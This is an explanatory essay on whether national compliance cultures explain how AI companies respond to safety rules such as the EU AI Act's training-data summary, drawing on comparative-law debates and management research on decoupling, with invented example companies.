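# How national corporate compliance cultures shape the effect of AI safety rules

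## The question, the possible responses and the problem of proof

Compliance culture means the habits and expectations that a country's companies share about how seriously, and in what form, to meet legal duties. It now matters to AI policy because governments in Europe, East Asia and the United States have written AI laws with overlapping requirements. A company that makes a large AI model may now have to assess the model's risks, publish documents about it, report serious accidents and label its output. Whether these duties make AI safer depends on how companies respond to them. Lawyers and business researchers have long suspected that the response varies with a company's home country, and that identical rules can produce real safety work in one place and paperwork in another. The question is how much national culture explains such differences, compared with inspection, penalties, resources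 and commercial interest.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places a narrow duty on "providers", its word for the makers of general-purpose AI models. These are models usable for many tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Under *Article 53*, which the European Commission displays with amendments up to 27 July 2026, every provider must publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should make training data more transparent and help people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders, to exercise their rights.

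Providers fill in a fixed form, which the Commission issued in July 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the form as six pages long, with fields for the provider and the model, each kind of data source (public datasets, private datasets, material scraped from websites, users' own data, synthetic data), and how the provider handled limits on data mining and removed illegal content.

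### Six ways to answer a rule

Suppose four companies from four countries have each trained a model on the same mix of scraped web pages, a licensed news archive, their users' conversations and text that another model generated.

At Alder, engineers check the web crawler's logs, fill in every field of the summary that applies, and set up a register of sources so that the next model's summary will be accurate too. A newspaper publisher who reads the summary can tell whether to write to Alder's lawyers. This is *substantive compliance*, which means changing what the company does to achieve the rule's aim.

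Birch does all that, adds a 300-page annex listing every web domain it visited, and delays the model's release for four months while two law firms read the annex. This is *overcompliance*, doing or reporting more than the rule requires, usually to avoid blame. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the form as a "common minimal baseline", so companies can report more, and some of the extra information will help readers. But a 300-page annex may also make it harder to find the one line that the publisher needed.

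Cedar gives the form to a junior lawyer, who fills in every field in an afternoon without anyone opening the logs. The entry on scraped data lists "a variety of publicly available sources", and the entry on data mining says that the company respects applicable law. This is *box-ticking*, which means producing the required documents without changing the conduct the rule governs. Other writers call it symbolic compliance, ceremonial adoption, ritualism or mock compliance. Management researchers also use the term *decoupling* for a gap between a company's formal policy and its practice, or between its practice and the result the rule seeks.

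Dogwood trained partly on a library of pirated books but leaves it out of an otherwise tidy summary. This is *evasion*, which means breaking the rule and hiding or ignoring the breach.

A company can also get around the duty. *Avoision*, a word that tax writers made from "avoidance" and "evasion", means meeting the letter of a rule, or arranging for it not to apply, while defeating its purpose. The AI Act makes this possible because models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 need no summary until 2 August 2027, so a provider might present what is really a new model as an update of an old one. (Blankvoort and colleagues use the word more loosely, to include obfuscation and delay.) *Exit* means withholding or withdrawing a product from a market so that the market's rules do not apply. It is lawful, and a company can choose it because it sincerely judges that complying would cost too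 much.

Real companies are harder to sort into these categories than invented ones, because an outsider sees only the summary and not the training data. Dogwood's summary may look as good as Alder's. Blankvoort and colleagues built the most careful instrument so far for this duty, a list of 242 items that an evaluator scores individually, designed with "good faith" and "bad faith" answers in mind. To reward openness, they treat the form's optional fields as mandatory. That is sensible for improving summaries, but a high score can then come from either Alder's diligence or Birch's nervousness, a difference that matters to anyone studying culture. By January 2026 they had found only four summaries, and one similar document, to score.

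### Legal culture and compliance culture

*Legal culture* covers the values and attitudes in a society that determine when people turn to the law, obey it or work around it. The legal historian Lawrence Friedman gave the term roughly this meaning in 1969. Compliance culture is narrower and belongs to companies. The two can differ within a country. For example, citizens may distrust the courts while exporters document every part they make, because their foreign customers have insisted on it for decades.

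Both ideas can easily lead to a circular argument. If the only evidence that a country has a strong compliance culture is that its companies comply, then culture cannot explain why they comply. A useful study has to measure culture separately from the conduct it is supposed to cause, for instance by surveying managers or by studying how people from that country behave abroad.

Incentives can also be mistaken for culture. England and the United States share the common-law tradition, yet Americans have a reputation for being quicker to sue. The American judge Richard Posner compared the two countries in 1996 and observed that a similar lawsuit cost about the same in both, but that American courts awarded more in damages. Suing therefore paid better in the United States, which could explain a difference that might otherwise be put down to temperament. Over time the higher payoff may also create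 a habit of suing, and an observer who finds both cannot easily tell which one keeps the lawsuits coming.

### The AI rules as they stand in December 2026

Five bodies of law supply most of the material on AI companies.

| Rule | Date of effect | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | 2 February 2025; ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, 2 December 2026 | Fines up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million |
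| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Fines, once the rules apply |
| China, filing of generative AI services with the authorities | 15 August 2023 | Warnings, suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |
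| China, labelling of AI-generated content | 1 September 2025 | Penalties under other laws |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Fines up to 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | 4 June 2025 in part, 1 September 2025 in full | None |
| California, SB 53 (safety frameworks and incident reports from makers of the most advanced models) | 1 January 2026 | Civil penalties up to $1 million per violation |

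The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems shortly before they were due on 2 August 2026. High-risk systems are those whose failure could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that the first harmonised standard appeared only in October 2026. The delay did not apply to the duties on general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe pointed out when the amendments took effect on 27 July. The training-data summary has therefore been a legal duty for new models since August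 2025, though the Commission could not fine anyone for neglecting it during the first year.

### Why a difference between countries proves little

Suppose a survey finds that companies in one country comply with the substance of their AI law, while companies in another meet only the formal requirements of theirs. National culture might be the cause, but so might any other difference between the two countries.

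Fines are the easiest to see. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to €300 million for a breach of the EU's rules on general-purpose models, $1 million per violation in California, about $20,000 in South Korea and nothing in Japan. If it took more care over European rules than over Japanese ones, no theory of culture would be necessary. The same ceiling also weighs differently on companies of different sizes. Under *Article 101* of the AI Act the maximum is the higher of 3% of turnover and €15 million, and the two are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that point the fixed sum takes over, so for a company with €100 million in sales the ceiling is 15% of a year's turnover. (The Commission must still keep any actual fine proportionate.)

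Inspection also varies, and it may not follow the written law. The South Korean government has chosen guidance over punishment for the first year of its AI law. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reported that Amazon Web Services, the cloud company, held up this approach as a reference for other countries. Researchers often combine fines and inspection under the name *enforcement intensity*, which means how likely a breach is to be found and how much it then costs.

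A company's resources and its interest in a market affect how it responds to the rules. A large provider has a legal department that can complete forms in any language, while a start-up relies on its founder's spare time. A provider that sells to European banks needs good documentation to win contracts, whatever the law requires, while one with few European customers loses little by leaving the market. These exits also distort compliance counts, because the providers that remain are the ones that found the rules worth meeting.

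Differences in how the rules are worded also make compliance hard to compare. The EU's summary has numbered fields, so a company can fail to comply by leaving one empty. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes how California's SB 53 trusts the developers of the most advanced models to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies the power to check. It is much less clear what would count as failing that duty. In South Korea, the criteria for "high-impact" AI still concerned industry six months after the law began to apply, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Companies also influence the wording. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) traces how SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied. High compliance with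 a rule may therefore show only that companies had already succeeded in weakening it.

Two of these factors, inspection and norms, are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose companies in two countries have the same duty to test hiring software for bias, and each country's own authorities enforce it. In Country A, inspectors visit often and managers regard the duty as binding. In Country B, inspectors rarely visit and managers regard it as a formality. In substance, 90% of companies comply in A and 30% in B. The table shows the share expected to comply under each combination of inspection and norms if only inspection matters, and if only norms matter. The figures are invented.

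| | Strong norms | Weak norms |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong inspection** | Country A: 90% on both theories | 90% if only inspection matters; 30% if only norms matter |
| **Weak inspection** | 30% if only inspection matters; 90% if only norms matter | Country B: 30% on both theories |

Both theories fit A and B perfectly. Their predictions differ only for the mixed cells, where inspection is strong and norms are weak or the other way round, and the survey covered neither. Another theory, that either factor is enough by itself, would predict 90% in both mixed cells and fit A and B just as well. Six factors (culture, inspection, fines, resources, market interest and wording), each either strong or weak, give 64 combinations, but the table of AI laws above has only five jurisdictions.

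Countries with strong inspection and weak compliance norms, or the reverse, are also scarce, because inspection and norms reinforce each other. Decades of visits from competent inspectors teach managers to take rules seriously, and voters who expect companies to obey the law will pay for inspectors. This undermines the usual statistical remedy of comparing countries with the same level of inspection. If culture produced the inspection, holding inspection constant removes part of culture's effect. If inspection produced the culture, a researcher who finds that culture still matters may be crediting it with the effect of past inspections.

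### What a good test needs

A better design deliberately fills the mixed cells by observing companies or people from different countries under the same duty and the same inspector. Everyone then faces the same wording and, if the inspector is even-handed, the same chance of discovery and the same fine. Any remaining differences by country of origin are much more plausibly due to culture, though the researcher must still check that companies from one country are not simply richer or more dependent on the market.

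The AI Act comes close to this for general-purpose models. The Commission alone supervises them, so providers from San Francisco, Hangzhou and Paris answer to the same office under the same text. The high-risk rules do not yet apply, and when they do, they will mostly fall to national authorities, which brings back the problem of Countries A and B inside the Union. Even for general-purpose models, the test is still weak because there are few providers and enforcement has barely started. Where a country has only one or two notable providers, nobody can separate the effect of the country from that of the company. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about safety incidents. It also summarised an open letter whose signatories complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers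 declare about themselves.

From August 2025 to August 2026, companies had to publish a summary but could not be fined for failing to do so. This period has some value as evidence because habits and expectations ought to show most clearly when nobody is being punished. But companies knew that fines were coming, and some may have been waiting to see what their rivals did.

Direct evidence on AI is recent and thin, and the stronger tests come from older fields: tax, privacy, securities and accounting. Researchers in these fields can follow thousands of companies over many years, including companies from dozens of countries that answer to a single regulator. Experimenters have also given people from different countries the same task for the same money, with no inspector. These results may not carry over fully to AI. An auditor can check a tax return against the books, but a risk assessment for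 a language model has no right answer that can be checked this way, and the regulator often knows less about the model than the company does. Evidence about who cheats on duties that are easy to check may therefore be a poor guide to who complies only on paper with duties that are hard to check.

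## Comparative law: why the same rule may work differently elsewhere

Comparative lawyers, who study how legal systems differ, call a rule that moves from one system to another a *legal transplant*, and they have argued for fifty years about whether and how such rules change when they move. Their debate offers a reason, apart from differences in fines and inspections, why companies in two countries might sincerely follow the same text and still do different things.

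### Does a rule survive the journey?

The Scottish legal historian Alan Watson thought that rules move easily between societies. In *Legal Transplants* (1974), he argued that most legal change is borrowing and that a society's laws do not usually grow out of its own conditions. Western Europe, for example, adopted Roman law in conditions quite unlike those of Rome. Watson even traced the arrangement of Blackstone's *Commentaries*, an eighteenth-century survey of English law, through a French jurist's outline to a textbook that the emperor Justinian had issued twelve hundred years earlier. He attributed this borrowing to professional habit, because lawyers must argue from authority and a foreign code has an authority that a new idea lacks.

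This is good evidence of what law books contain, but finding the same rule on the sale of goods in Bologna and Edinburgh does not show whether merchants in either city followed it.

In *European Legal Systems Are Not Converging*, the comparative lawyer Pierre Legrand (1996) accepted that European countries were acquiring more rules in common but argued that rules are only the surface of a legal system. Even trivial conventions reflect a culture. English lawyers name a case after the parties because English courts began as arbitrators between real people, while French lawyers cite the court and the date because the decision comes from an organ of the state. By culture Legrand meant the shared mental frameworks of a community, and he cited Geert Hofstede, the Dutch psychologist whose scores for national cultures are used in much of the statistical work on compliance.

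In *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'*, Legrand (1997) argues that a rule consists of its words and their meaning, which readers supply from the legal culture that trained them. Readers in the receiving country come from a different legal culture, so they give the words a different meaning. On this view, the country ends up with a different rule, and no transplant has taken place.

Watson said he found only big words in this, with no substance, but his reply conceded a good deal. He said he had always held that a transplanted rule is not the same as it was at home. He compared it to a tomato seedling that a gardener sells, which may flourish or wither in different soil with different fertiliser. He complained that on Legrand's view no transplant had occurred at all. After that concession, the two men disagree mostly about what to count as "the same rule". Anyone interested in compliance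 needs to know how far conduct under a rule drifts from what its drafters wanted, and which rules drift most. Legrand cannot answer either question, because on his account every rule changes its meaning whenever it moves.

The German legal sociologist Gunther Teubner tried to supply an answer in *Legal Irritants* (1998). He objected that Legrand rested sweeping claims on thin evidence and could not account for the many rules that Western countries had borrowed quickly and smoothly. Against Watson, he cited William Ewald's studies of the American Revolution, which roughly supported Watson on private law (the law between individuals) but contradicted him on public law, which political upheaval had transformed. This matters here because AI safety rules are public law.

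Teubner's example was a European directive on consumer contracts, which Britain put into effect in 1994. Under the directive, a contract term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it tilts the contract heavily against the consumer. German judges and professors had spent most of the twentieth century building good faith into an elaborate system of duties. British judges disliked the idea, and in 1992 the House of Lords had called it "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties".

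Teubner expected the good faith rule to change in both British courts and British business. Judges would work out case by case what a landlord owes a tenant or a carrier owes a shipper, rather than derive duties from a general principle as German judges do. The change in business would go deeper. German duties to disclose, cooperate and renegotiate suit companies that have long relationships with their banks, suppliers and unions. British companies faced short-term finance and fierce competition, and Teubner thought they would meet a duty to cooperate with "cool indifference". Good faith would affect them, however, if judges used it to limit what powerful companies may do to weaker parties. He therefore proposed the term *legal irritant* for a foreign rule that sets off changes in both the law and the business around it, which nobody can control from outside.

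Later events fit parts of this forecast. In 2001 the House of Lords applied the consumer rules to a bank's loan agreements and interpreted good faith as fair and open dealing, which requires legible terms and forbids exploiting a customer's weakness. In 2013 a High Court judge implied a duty of good faith into a distribution contract, partly because of the kind of relationship the parties had. But English contract law as a whole has changed only modestly. In the late 2000s the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, was still promoting English law for having no general duty of good faith.

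Nearly any outcome short of perfect copying would fit Teubner's concept of "irritation", but an idea he adapted from the labour lawyer Otto Kahn-Freund makes his theory testable. Rules with only loose ties to the society around them move between countries fairly easily, while those closely tied to politics, business or technology are harder to move, because managers and engineers respond to pressures of their own as well as to a new statute. Applied to AI, this would mean that a rule on the format of a machine-readable label should work much the same in Seoul and Paris. A duty to assess a model's risks with outside experts should turn out differently in each place, because it affects how a company deals with scientists, rivals and officials. Teubner wrote about contracts, so this is an extrapolation, but researchers could check it.

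### The transplant effect

Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001) tested a related idea statistically in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*. They examined how 49 non-socialist countries had acquired their modern legal systems, mostly during the nineteenth century. They classed ten as "origins", such as England, France and Germany, which developed their law largely at home. The other 39 had received theirs from abroad, which supports Watson's argument.

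Of the 39 countries that received foreign law, 11 counted as "receptive" because they had adapted it to local conditions or because their people already knew its principles. Japan adapted the law it borrowed. Its reformers studied several foreign systems, drafted on French lines, settled on a mainly German civil code, and left room for local custom. Australia's settlers already knew English law and brought it with them. The other 28 countries counted as "unreceptive". Colombia, for instance, copied a Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly, and the few changes it made showed little understanding of how the rules worked in business.

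The researchers measured what they call legality by combining five ratings from 1980 to 1995: court efficiency, the rule of law, freedom from corruption, and investors' safety from expropriation and from governments that repudiate contracts. Unreceptive countries scored about three points lower on the combined index, or 70% of a standard deviation, after controlling for French legal origin and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. French origin was associated with a score 48% of a standard deviation lower. Receptive countries scored as well as the countries where the laws originated, and there was no detectable difference between English, German and Scandinavian law. With ratings from 1997–98, the gap for unreceptive countries grew to 87% of a standard deviation, while the gap for French origin shrank to 35% and was on the edge of statistical significance.

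How a country received its law predicted the later quality of its legal institutions better than the legal family the law came from. Watson was right that countries borrow law, but whether the borrowed law works evidently depends partly on the receiving society. The eleven receptive countries pose a difficulty for Legrand, though he could reply that a rule may work well in a new country and still mean something different there.

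The estimate is less certain than these figures make it look. Only four of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged to the OECD, and only three of the other 21 did not. The regression therefore relies mainly on these seven countries to separate the effect of reception from that of OECD membership. Comparisons of inspection and norms have the same shortage of mixed cases. Berkowitz and colleagues suggest that poor reception may itself have kept countries out of the OECD, in which case their estimate is too low. The coding also involves judgement. Hong Kong counts as unreceptive, although the 1844 ordinance that introduced English law made an exception where it did not suit local circumstances. The ratings also describe courts and governments, not companies. South Korea is classed as unreceptive because Japan imposed its codes there under colonial rule, which is little evidence of how a Korean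 company will treat an AI law passed by its own parliament.

The policy advice from Berkowitz and colleagues has held up better. They cautiously recommend that a country borrow a law from one with a similar legal heritage, or spend heavily on information and training before adopting it, so that the people who must use the law understand it.

### How officials and companies deal with each other

The American political scientist Robert Kagan studied the officials, lawyers and managers who work with the law, as well as its text. He called the American pattern *adversarial legalism*, which he defined as policymaking, enforcement and dispute resolution "by means of lawyer-dominated litigation" (quoted in *American Adversarialism*). Its two main features are *formal legal contestation*, in which opposing interests readily invoke their legal rights and go to court over them, and *litigant activism*,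 in which the parties and their lawyers, not a judge or an official, find the evidence and frame the arguments. *Kagan the Explorer* (The Regulatory Review, 2013) stresses that the results are mixed. The parties can contest even the purpose and fairness of a rule, and this openness helped lawyers to reform brutal prisons and expose the secrets of the asbestos and tobacco industries.

Kagan explained the pattern mainly through institutions. Americans ask a great deal of government but distrust it, so they divide power among agencies, states and courts, and let private parties sue to enforce the law. Kagan turned to the practical consequences of this style in *How Much Do National Styles of Law Matter?*, the opening chapter of a volume of company case studies he edited with Lee Axelrad. He held that national systems differ in how the law works in practice as well as in what it says.

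David Vogel's *National Styles of Regulation* (1986) compared environmental regulation in Britain and the United States. British inspectors negotiated with each company and seldom prosecuted, while American agencies applied detailed rules and companies fought them in court. Vogel nevertheless judged that the two countries had made roughly equal progress against pollution. Melnick's review of the book, *Exceptional Regulation* (1986), argued that such work upset the old picture of the United States as the land of the free market, because it found American regulation stricter and more adversarial than western Europe's. According to *Environmental Enforcement*, which also compares the two countries, critics of the US Environmental Protection Agency argue that an agency acting more as adviser than as policeman could reach the same goals at lower cost.

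"Cooperative" is a loose label, though. Lahusen (2000), in *The Good Government*, compared cooperative environmental regulation in Britain, France, Germany and the United States, and argued that each country organises cooperation in its own way. National styles also change. *The Same Only Different*, a set of reflections on Kagan, points out that other countries have done much since the Second World War to catch up with the United States in letting courts review legislation.

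Kagan and Vogel both describe the system that a company faces, which may differ from the habits it brings from home. A French company in California faces the same plaintiffs' lawyers as its American neighbours. If Kagan is right, it will soon write its risk assessments with those lawyers in mind, either padding them, as the invented company Birch did, or putting as little as possible on paper. On this view, the regulator's country should matter a great deal and the company's country of origin hardly at all. If managers instead carry their compliance culture with them, the reverse should be true.

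### Is legal culture too vague to explain anything?

Lawrence Friedman's concept of legal culture would cover all of this, but Roger Cotterrell, a British sociologist of law, criticised it for being so broad. In a 1997 essay he argued that it includes too many things (attitudes, institutions, behaviour) at too many levels (a profession, a nation, the whole West) for anyone to isolate it as a cause. Friedman conceded in the same volume that the concept was abstract and slippery, but said it was no worse than other standard ideas in social science, and that a broad category is useful for grouping narrower ones, some of which researchers can measure.

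That reply keeps the term but gives up most of the explanation, because any remaining causal effect comes from the narrower things. David Nelken, who edited the volume, has since treated legal culture chiefly as a name for stable patterns of behaviour and attitudes towards law, which need explaining. A study by the German sociologist Erhard Blankenburg shows why this is wise. He compared the Netherlands with the neighbouring German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, which was socially and economically similar, and found that the Dutch took far fewer disputes to court. Blankenburg attributed this to the cheap alternatives available to Dutch people, such as complaint boards and accessible legal advice, which settled disputes before anyone sued, rather than to a peaceable Dutch temperament.

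Recent work on AI law has mostly used the concept of legal culture in its broad form. Karpiuk-Wawryszuk and Kasprowicz (2025), in *Legal Cultures and Strategies for Implementing Artificial Intelligence Regulations*, build on Legrand's work and review lawmaking in the United States, China and the European Union. They suggest that common-law systems, which build on precedent, may adapt more flexibly to AI, while continental systems may seek a comprehensive framework. They also expect a rule's effect to depend on how developers understand it, and warn that the EU's approach may run into difficulties in other cultures. But they study statutes, executive orders and policy papers, not how companies behave.

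The pattern is shaky even as an account of lawmaking. Japan, whose codes descend from German law, left penalties out of its AI law, while California, a common-law jurisdiction, wrote them into SB 53. The paper itself reports a simpler motive for American restraint, which is that Republicans in Congress feared losing the country's technological lead.

### What would count against a cultural account

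If companies from many countries answer to one inspector and, other things being equal, their home country makes no difference to how they behave, compliance culture explains nothing in that setting. If companies from one country behave differently under different regulators, and like the local companies each time, the evidence favours Kagan and Vogel.

The timing of improvements is another way to check whether culture matters. Habits change slowly, so companies used to box-ticking should lag behind others when fines rise. If companies everywhere improve at the same pace within a year of the first large penalty, the penalty was probably enough to change their behavior by itself.

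A national compliance culture should also appear across more than one kind of legal duty. If a country's companies are scrupulous about privacy and careless about exhaust emissions, it may have habits in particular industries, but it hardly has a national compliance culture. The same is true if its banks and software start-ups differ more from each other than from their counterparts abroad.

Researchers can test Teubner's version separately by comparing how the EU's directives on securities markets, which put nearly the same text into many national legal systems, have worked in each country. If simple technical duties diverge between countries as much as duties that reach deep into business relationships, the distinction between loose and tight ties is of no use. Legrand's version is harder to test, because no amount of similar conduct could show that two communities of lawyers mean the same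 thing by a rule.

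## Management research: how companies choose a response

Management researchers, unlike most comparative lawyers, study what happens to a rule inside the organisations that must follow it, rather than how courts and officials interpret it. Since the 1970s, they have described in some detail how a company can adopt a rule in full without changing its work. Most of their explanations are based on the company's situation rather than its nationality, which makes them the main alternatives to a cultural explanation.

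### How a rule becomes paperwork

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) distinguishes an organisation's formal structure (its departments, job titles, written policies and programmes) from its daily work. Meyer and Rowan thought organisations build formal structure to meet outside expectations as well as to coordinate work, the reason most theorists assumed. Laws, professions and public opinion determine what a proper organisation looks like, and one that lacks the expected parts looks negligent. A company therefore needs safety rules, a safety department and No Smoking signs, "regardless of their enforcement", because a court or an insurer may ask whether it had them.

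Parts that a company adopts for this reason often fit its work badly. Lawmakers and professional bodies write rules for organisations in general, but the work involves particular cases, and different outsiders may make conflicting demands. If managers enforced every policy, the work would suffer, and if they measured how well the policies worked, they would create a record of their own failures. So they keep the policies, let staff sort out the work informally, and check little, which is what "decoupling" originally meant.

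The arrangement lasts because outsiders such as boards, accrediting bodies and government agencies tend to accept credentials and reports at face value. They do so because an inspection implies that somebody may be incompetent or dishonest. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. Staff who trust one another often work hard to make things run, regardless of the written procedures.

They also expected decoupling to be more common where results are hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but it is harder to show that a school taught a pupil badly. An AI company's risk assessment is more like schooling, because a regulator has no right answer to check it against.

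Meyer and Rowan also expected organisations to have more elaborate formal structures in more modernised societies, even when their work is no more complex. On this view, box-ticking should be common where many laws, professions and consultants define what a responsible company has. This runs against the common assumption that it is mainly a habit of countries with weak law. Meyer and Rowan illustrated their hypothesis mainly with American schools, hospitals and businesses, and did not test it.

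### When courts accept the paperwork

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how companies respond when a law is vague, and how their response then changes the law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade employers to discriminate but did not spell out what a fair employer had to do. Employers created equal-opportunity offices, anti-harassment policies and grievance procedures to show that they were complying. Personnel managers and lawyers promoted these structures until they became standard practice, as privacy officers later did with data-protection programmes. Some of the structures changed how companies hired and promoted people, but others changed very little. Judges, who also lacked a clear standard, then began to treat the structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. Edelman called this process *legal endogeneity*, because the organisations a law regulates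 end up supplying its meaning.

In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the last step on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do so when the plaintiffs lacked clout and when the case depended on something about the organisation that a judge could not observe. A follow-up, *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used a representative sample of opinions from the same period and found that employers fared much better when judges relied on these structures without examining them.

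This does not show that all those employers had discriminated. Some may have won because their procedures worked, and written opinions leave out the many disputes that the parties settled. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's 2016 book, lists open questions, including under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective.

AI safety rules have both features that Edelman thought important. Duties such as California's leave the company to design its own risk management, and the quality that matters is hidden inside the model and the company. The EU has also written a form of deference into law. Under the AI Act, authorities presume that a high-risk system conforms if its maker has followed the harmonised standards, which private standards bodies draft. Deferring to these standards is reasonable if they require tests whose results an inspector can repeat.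 If they mainly require documented procedures, the presumption will protect companies like the invented Cedar.

Edelman's evidence comes from the United States, which Kagan described as unusually devoted to lawsuits. Officials who supervise companies continuously can check how those companies apply their policies in ways that a judge reading court filings cannot. They may also get used to the companies' documents and stop checking. Her sample does not show which happens more often.

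### When the work is done and the aim is missed

Both accounts so far concern companies that do not do what their policies say. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, called this *policy–practice decoupling*. Cedar is an example, because it filled in its training-data summary without opening the logs. Bromley and Powell argued that another form, *means–ends decoupling*, had become more common and more serious. In this form, the company carries out the policy, but the work does little for the goal. Alder, which checked its logs carefully, would be an example if no copyright holder could use the accurate summary it published. Bromley and Powell expected organisations in this position to grow more complicated internally, reform themselves endlessly and divert resources from their main purpose.

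Organisations that adopt a policy for show may put real effort into it once auditors and the public begin to check, yet still not get the intended result. Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022) described this sequence in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, a review of management research published between 2000 and 2021. One of their examples is the British police, who introduced part-time working and ended up with only slightly more part-time posts.

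Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argued that there is an unavoidable trade-off between making producers comply with a standard and achieving the standard's purpose. He wrote about voluntary standards for goods such as sustainably logged timber and fair-trade coffee, where outsiders can hardly see what producers do or trace the effects. To prevent cheating, standard-setters write concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives to them. But forests and farms differ, and causes are hard to separate, so uniform rules suit many places badly and leave local people no room for judgement. Measures that stop producers from complying only on paper can therefore make their work serve the standard's purpose less well. Wijen thought that standard-setters could reduce but not remove the problem by writing rules with the whole system in mind, encouraging companies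 to adopt the goal as their own, and allowing special standards for particular settings. His argument is theoretical, and the studies of sustainability standards that he cites disagree, with some finding clear benefits and others little or none.

The same trade-off applies to AI. If a rule lists the exact tests a model must pass, compliance is easy to check, but a company could run every test honestly and still release a model that fails in a way nobody had listed. A rule that tells companies to assess "serious risks" covers the unlisted failure, but a company could respond with a general statement. A comparison of countries by completed tests could therefore rank one country's companies highest even though their models are no safer. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) addresses a similar problem in research on corporate responsibility, calling for studies to look beyond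 whether companies carry out their social programmes to what those programmes do for society and the environment.

### Why companies under the same pressure respond differently

In early theories of this kind, companies seemed rather passive. In 1991 the Canadian management scholar Christine Oliver pointed out that companies also bargain, hide and fight, and listed five strategic responses in order of increasing resistance. The AI examples in the table are illustrations.

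| Oliver's response | What the company does | Example under an AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Follows the rule from habit, by imitating others or by choice | Publishes an accurate summary of its training data |
| Compromise | Balances competing demands, meets part of the rule or bargains | Offers the regulator some of the tests it asked for |
| Avoidance | Hides behind a show of conformity, keeps inspectors away from its work or leaves | Files a hollow risk assessment, or withholds the model |
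| Defiance | Ignores, disputes or attacks the rule | Refuses to publish and goes to court |
| Manipulation | Recruits, influences or controls the people who make the rule | Lobbies to have a liability clause removed |

Oliver's list omits overcompliance because she was studying resistance. She expected companies to resist more when conforming would bring them little standing or profit, when they depended little on whoever was making the demand, when several parties made incompatible demands, and when the rule had little legal force. A country's institutions affect most of these conditions, but any of them can hold without its managers having distinctive values.

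Companies from the same region and industry also differ a good deal. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinationals in seven industries that had all adopted social responsibility policies. They grouped the companies into pairs and threes of similar size and international reach, each with at least one company that put its policy into practice and at least one that did not. Between late 2005 and early 2007 they interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, such as campaigners, regulators and unions.

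They found two ways that a company's practice comes to differ from its policy. Where outsiders could not see into the company, managers who regarded the policy as a threat to their interests faked compliance, while those who saw an opportunity in it tended to carry it out. Where outsiders wanted conflicting things and managers disagreed about how to read the situation, the company muddled through, with local units each improvising a response and nobody planning to deceive anyone. An executive at a chemicals company explained that "we can't manage everything from the center". A regulator may therefore deter a company that is faking compliance with a larger fine, but the fine will not by itself help a company whose safety and product teams have never agreed on what the policy means.

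Three of the six companies from Britain and North America carried out their policies, as did two of the seven from northern Europe and two of the four from southern Europe. Crilly and colleagues chose companies that differed, so these counts cannot show how common each response is in any region. But companies from the same region responded differently, so home region alone does not determine a company's response. The policies were voluntary, and a legal duty with fines might leave less room for variation.

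### One company, ten countries

Kostova and Roth (2002), in *Adoption of an organizational practice by subsidiaries of multinational corporations*, came closer to isolating the effect of country. They studied how one multinational's subsidiaries adopted a quality-management practice that headquarters wanted all of them to use. They surveyed 534 managers and 3,238 other employees at 104 sites in ten countries. Because every site had the same owner and was asked to adopt the same practice, neither factor could explain differences between sites.

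Kostova and Roth measured separately whether employees did what the practice required and whether they believed in it. They found four patterns across sites: employees did both, did neither, believed in the practice but did little about it, or carried it out without believing in it. They called the last pattern *ceremonial adoption*. It differs from box-ticking as defined here because the employees do the work. But a site where nobody values a practice seems likely to drop it, or reduce it to paperwork, once headquarters stops watching.

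In their model, two main factors influenced how a site adopted the practice. The first was the host country's institutions, meaning its laws, what people there commonly knew about the practice, and what they valued. The second was the site's relationship with headquarters, including whether its staff trusted the parent company, identified with it and depended on it. The survey generally supported the model, so the host country was associated with how a site adopted the practice, even among sites with the same owner.

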